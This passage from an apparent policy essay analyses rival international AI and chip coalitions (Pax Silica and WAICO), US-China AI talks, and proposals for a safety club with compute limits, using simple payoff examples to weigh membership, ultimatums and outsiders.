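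A better argument for supporters of a chip club is that Helberg has already brought together most of the five governments whose consent it would need. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have all signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and Taiwan takes part in some form. Pax Pass could also help, since Bean notes that tracking cargo in real time would make export controls on AI chips easier to enforce. The tracking records could also feed the chip registry that Belfield proposes.

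The grouping exists to secure supply chains and reduce dependence on China, so it lacks a reason to use these tools for safety. Governments that joined to get investment might refuse a later request to restrain their developers, especially the many that have just promised to favour growth over strict regulation. Rapid growth to 25 signatories is weak evidence of what members would accept, because joining requires almost nothing of them.

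Belfield's registry would be the easiest addition, because it would also help Washington stop smuggling. A duty to test models before release would be harder to add, because it would slow members' companies down and do nothing for supply chains.

### Kazakhstan and the demand to choose

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of WAICO in July. As of an August Reuters report, it was the only country known to have joined both. Its large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need make it valuable to either side. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. The United States had announced the joint economic zone in his country only weeks earlier.

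On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Without naming China, the draft said they could not belong to both coalitions: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment and more than a "membership subscription". Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) said countries that joined the Chinese coalition would be excluded from the American one. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change.

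Whether such an ultimatum works depends on what each club offers. Suppose a safety club gives a state benefits worth 7 a year but has rules that cost it 6, while a rival club offers benefits worth 3 and has no rules.

| The state joins | Benefits | Cost of rules | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither club | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The safety club | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| The rival club | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both clubs | 10 | 6 | 4 |

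A state that is allowed to join both clubs will do so, and it will follow the safety rules. If the safety club makes it choose, it will join the rival and won't follow those rules. The safety club could change that choice by raising its benefits above 9. But with benefits that high, the state would have joined even without the ultimatum, so forcing it to choose would not improve safety.

A club can still have good reasons to forbid double membership. A member of both might pass restricted technology to the rival, or sell it the minerals the first club was counting on. Taking members away could also break up a rival whose benefits depend on its size. These reasons apply more to Pax Silica, which exists to secure supplies in competition with China, than to a safety club. A safety club could even benefit from having a member that also belonged to the rival, because that country would have accepted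 the rules and could report on how each side applied them.

Pax Silica is currently in a weak position to issue an ultimatum. Its rules place few burdens on members, but so do WAICO's, and Pax Silica has not delivered most of what it promised. A government that had to choose today would have to guess which side would deliver.

### How competition changes what states accept

With two clubs recruiting, states can bargain for better terms. Kazakhstan has obtained promises from both sides. India joined Pax Silica, but Bhandari expects it to keep hedging against dependence on the United States for critical technology. The EU signed shortly after the Commission adopted a package that includes a second Chips Act to strengthen European chip production. The Dutch company ASML controls a crucial step in chipmaking, but the Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe bargains less well than it could because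 its countries lack a common semiconductor policy.

A club can offer members better terms by increasing their benefits, which can be good for everyone, or by weakening its rules. In the example, the safety club could match its rival without increasing benefits by cutting the cost of its rules from 6 to below 4. If safety falls in proportion to cost, the club would lose more than a third of the protection it was founded to provide. Governments will often prefer weaker rules, because larger benefits show up in their budgets, unlike lost safety.

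Competition also makes it harder to punish a member that breaks the rules. In the earlier example of a two-year suspension, cheating saved a member 6 but carried an expected loss of 10, so the member complied. If the suspended member can join a rival whose benefits are worth half as much as the first club's, the expected loss falls to 5, which is less than the 6 saved, so the member gains by cheating.

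WAICO can do little to undercut a chip club for now, because American export controls keep China short of chips. Bhandari points out that Chinese companies give up markets such as India to meet demand at home. China can offer training and free models instead, and states that don't need large data centres may find those enough.

The controls that limit what China can offer today also give it a reason to build its own chip supply, which would remove the limit. Suppose exclusion from a chip club costs an outsider 5 a year, and the outsider could become self-sufficient for a single payment of 30. The investment would pay for itself in six years. Now suppose the club makes a standing offer to admit the outsider on terms that would leave it only 2 a year worse off than having its own supply. Self-sufficiency would then save 2 a year, and the investment would take 15 years to pay off. A standing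 offer of membership can therefore slow a rival's chip programme, provided the rival believes the offer will last.

China may no longer believe that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence but had placed few orders because China was trying to develop its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending the controls, but his account matches other reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips they are allowed to buy. Offering to sell them more would probably not change this without safeguards against a sudden cutoff.

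### China's objection and the American defence

China publicly objects that Pax Silica shuts countries out. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. It argues that excluding China will raise costs and lose American companies customers, because AI depends on open-source software, hardware from many countries and varied markets. It also argues that a few countries should not set the rules for a technology that affects everyone.

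The United States defends Pax Silica on security grounds. In a talk at the Hudson Institute, Helberg called it an economic security coalition, founded on the view that a country's security is inseparable from its technological edge. Its concerns include economic coercion and reliance on a few suppliers of critical minerals. As Stanciuc notes, China has borne out those concerns by using its near-monopolies in minerals to retaliate in the tariff war. Helberg also denies that the initiative serves only American interests, and cites Israel and the Emirates as countries that have used American technology to build strong industries of their own.

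China is right that exclusion is expensive for both sides, and its own conduct with minerals shows why its customers want other suppliers. The argument about legitimacy is weaker against Pax Silica as it stands, because an agreement among ten governments to protect their own supply chains doesn't set AI rules for anyone else. It would be much stronger against a safety club that wrote limits on AI training and then asked China to accept them. The club's founders could answer it only by letting China help write the limits.

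### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two governments have meanwhile started to deal with AI directly, outside both groupings. Their leaders met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said that this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

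They met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The only specific guardrail to emerge concerns weapons. Bessent said that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

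The first of those rules would cover every military decision that uses AI, including a drone's choice of target, while the second would cover only major operations and leave smaller ones to machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Outsiders would also find compliance very hard to check, since a human who approves a machine's plan in two seconds is still formally involved.

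The leaders disagreed on wider rules. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So neither government has accepted anything close to a halt to frontier AI.

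Still, the two states reached an understanding at the summit that any halt would require, and neither paid the other for it. A war started by a machine would endanger both, so each has reason to show restraint as long as the other does. The agreement also required little of them, because neither government has said it wants to hand control of major attacks to AI. The result fits Katzke and Futerman's view that rival powers mainly need assurance about each other, but it does not show whether they would accept a limit that slowed their companies.

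The meeting came three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement. The controls evidently didn't prevent a modest agreement, though they may make a more demanding one harder to reach. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips remained a major dispute. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

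### Three approaches to an indispensable outsider

A club that cannot achieve its purpose without a particular state could offer that state special terms. China obtained a fund for developing countries before it joined the ozone treaty, and in AI it might ask for a guaranteed supply of chips, a longer timetable or an equal vote on the rules. The other members could often accept such terms, but granting them would encourage other states to ask for the same. The founders would therefore need to justify them on grounds that few other states could claim, such as hosting a large share of the world's frontier training.

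Pax Silica could hardly make this offer to China, because reducing dependence on China is one of its purposes. A safety agreement that included both the United States and China would have to be separate from Pax Silica. It could still have many of the same members, and the chip suppliers among them could provide its rewards.

The two sides could also keep their own clubs and adopt a few common rules. For example, Pax Silica and WAICO might both require members to report serious AI incidents, using the same definition of an incident. Each would use its own benefits to make members comply. A state could not escape such a rule by moving from one club to the other, and a country like Kazakhstan that belonged to both would have to comply only once. This arrangement would not require Washington to join a Chinese-led organization or Beijing to accept American membership terms.

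Common rules would probably be weak at first, since each club could block whatever it disliked and might overlook violations by its own members. This would do limited harm if the rules only required incident reports, but if they limited frontier training, one lenient club could undo the other's restraint. The two clubs would therefore need joint inspections before they could rely on such limits. WAICO is not yet fully operational, and Washington opposes global AI rules, so common rules are more likely to start in the bilateral dialogue.

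The harshest approach is to deny an outsider what it needs to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues set out how a coalition could do this in their 2025 proposal to prevent premature superintelligence. Members themselves would accept strict limits:

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ computing operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
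| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Holding more chips than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Prohibited |

The coalition would start by refusing to export AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and by working to stop smuggling. If an outsider pursued superintelligence anyway, members would turn to diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The proposal compares these measures to past interventions against states that broke arms control agreements.

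These measures are designed for a coalition that the United States and China already lead together. Scher and colleagues think that two such powerful states could attract nearly all the others or suppress the remaining projects. That is plausible for a country that has to import its chips. It is little help if China itself stays out, because China can make chips, retaliate by restricting mineral exports and defend its data centres. An American-led club that tried to stop a Chinese project by force would risk a war between nuclear powers.

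Like any exclusion from chips, denial would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The coalition's ban on research is meant to slow this trend, but it would not bind scientists in countries that refuse to join. Denial can work for longer when fewer capable states remain outside, so it makes most sense as a last resort against a few holdouts after the leading powers have reached an agreement.

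Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The United States and China could take those early steps without deciding how to treat outsiders. For example, they could hold a regular dialogue to exchange information about dangerous incidents, which would also give each side some practice in judging whether the other keeps its word.

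### The objection from poorer states

A club that withholds technology can hurt countries that did not help create the danger. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO has at least ten African founders. In June, Jewish Insider and The National named 22 countries as Pax Silica members, none of them African.

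China proposed WAICO, hosts it and leads its work, and its members have no reported power over Chinese AI developers. But WAICO has given many governments a formal role that Pax Silica has not offered them, and that role may matter more to them than the small number of training places.

The superintelligence proposal would give poorer states even less influence at first. The United States and China would be the initial members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules faster. Speed is a good reason to let a few states set technical limits, since an outdated limit could allow a catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone how to share the benefits of AI, because that decision can wait for a wider vote.

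Joining a club can also create problems within a country. In the Philippines, a Pax Silica member, the government's American partners plan an AI and industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Tens of thousands of people have protested against it, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). Many people may see a benefit their government accepts on their behalf as a burden. If a later government cancelled the project, the club would lose both the site and the reward meant to keep the country in it.

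A safety club could answer much of the objection by withholding only what a state would need for frontier development. Hosted medical tools, basic training and small numbers of chips could be open to everyone. Withholding these would put almost no pressure on the United States or China, and having 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would not bring a country close to building superintelligence. The club would lose a little of its power to recruit poorer states, but it could make up for this by paying members for necessary safety work, such as tracking chips through their ports.
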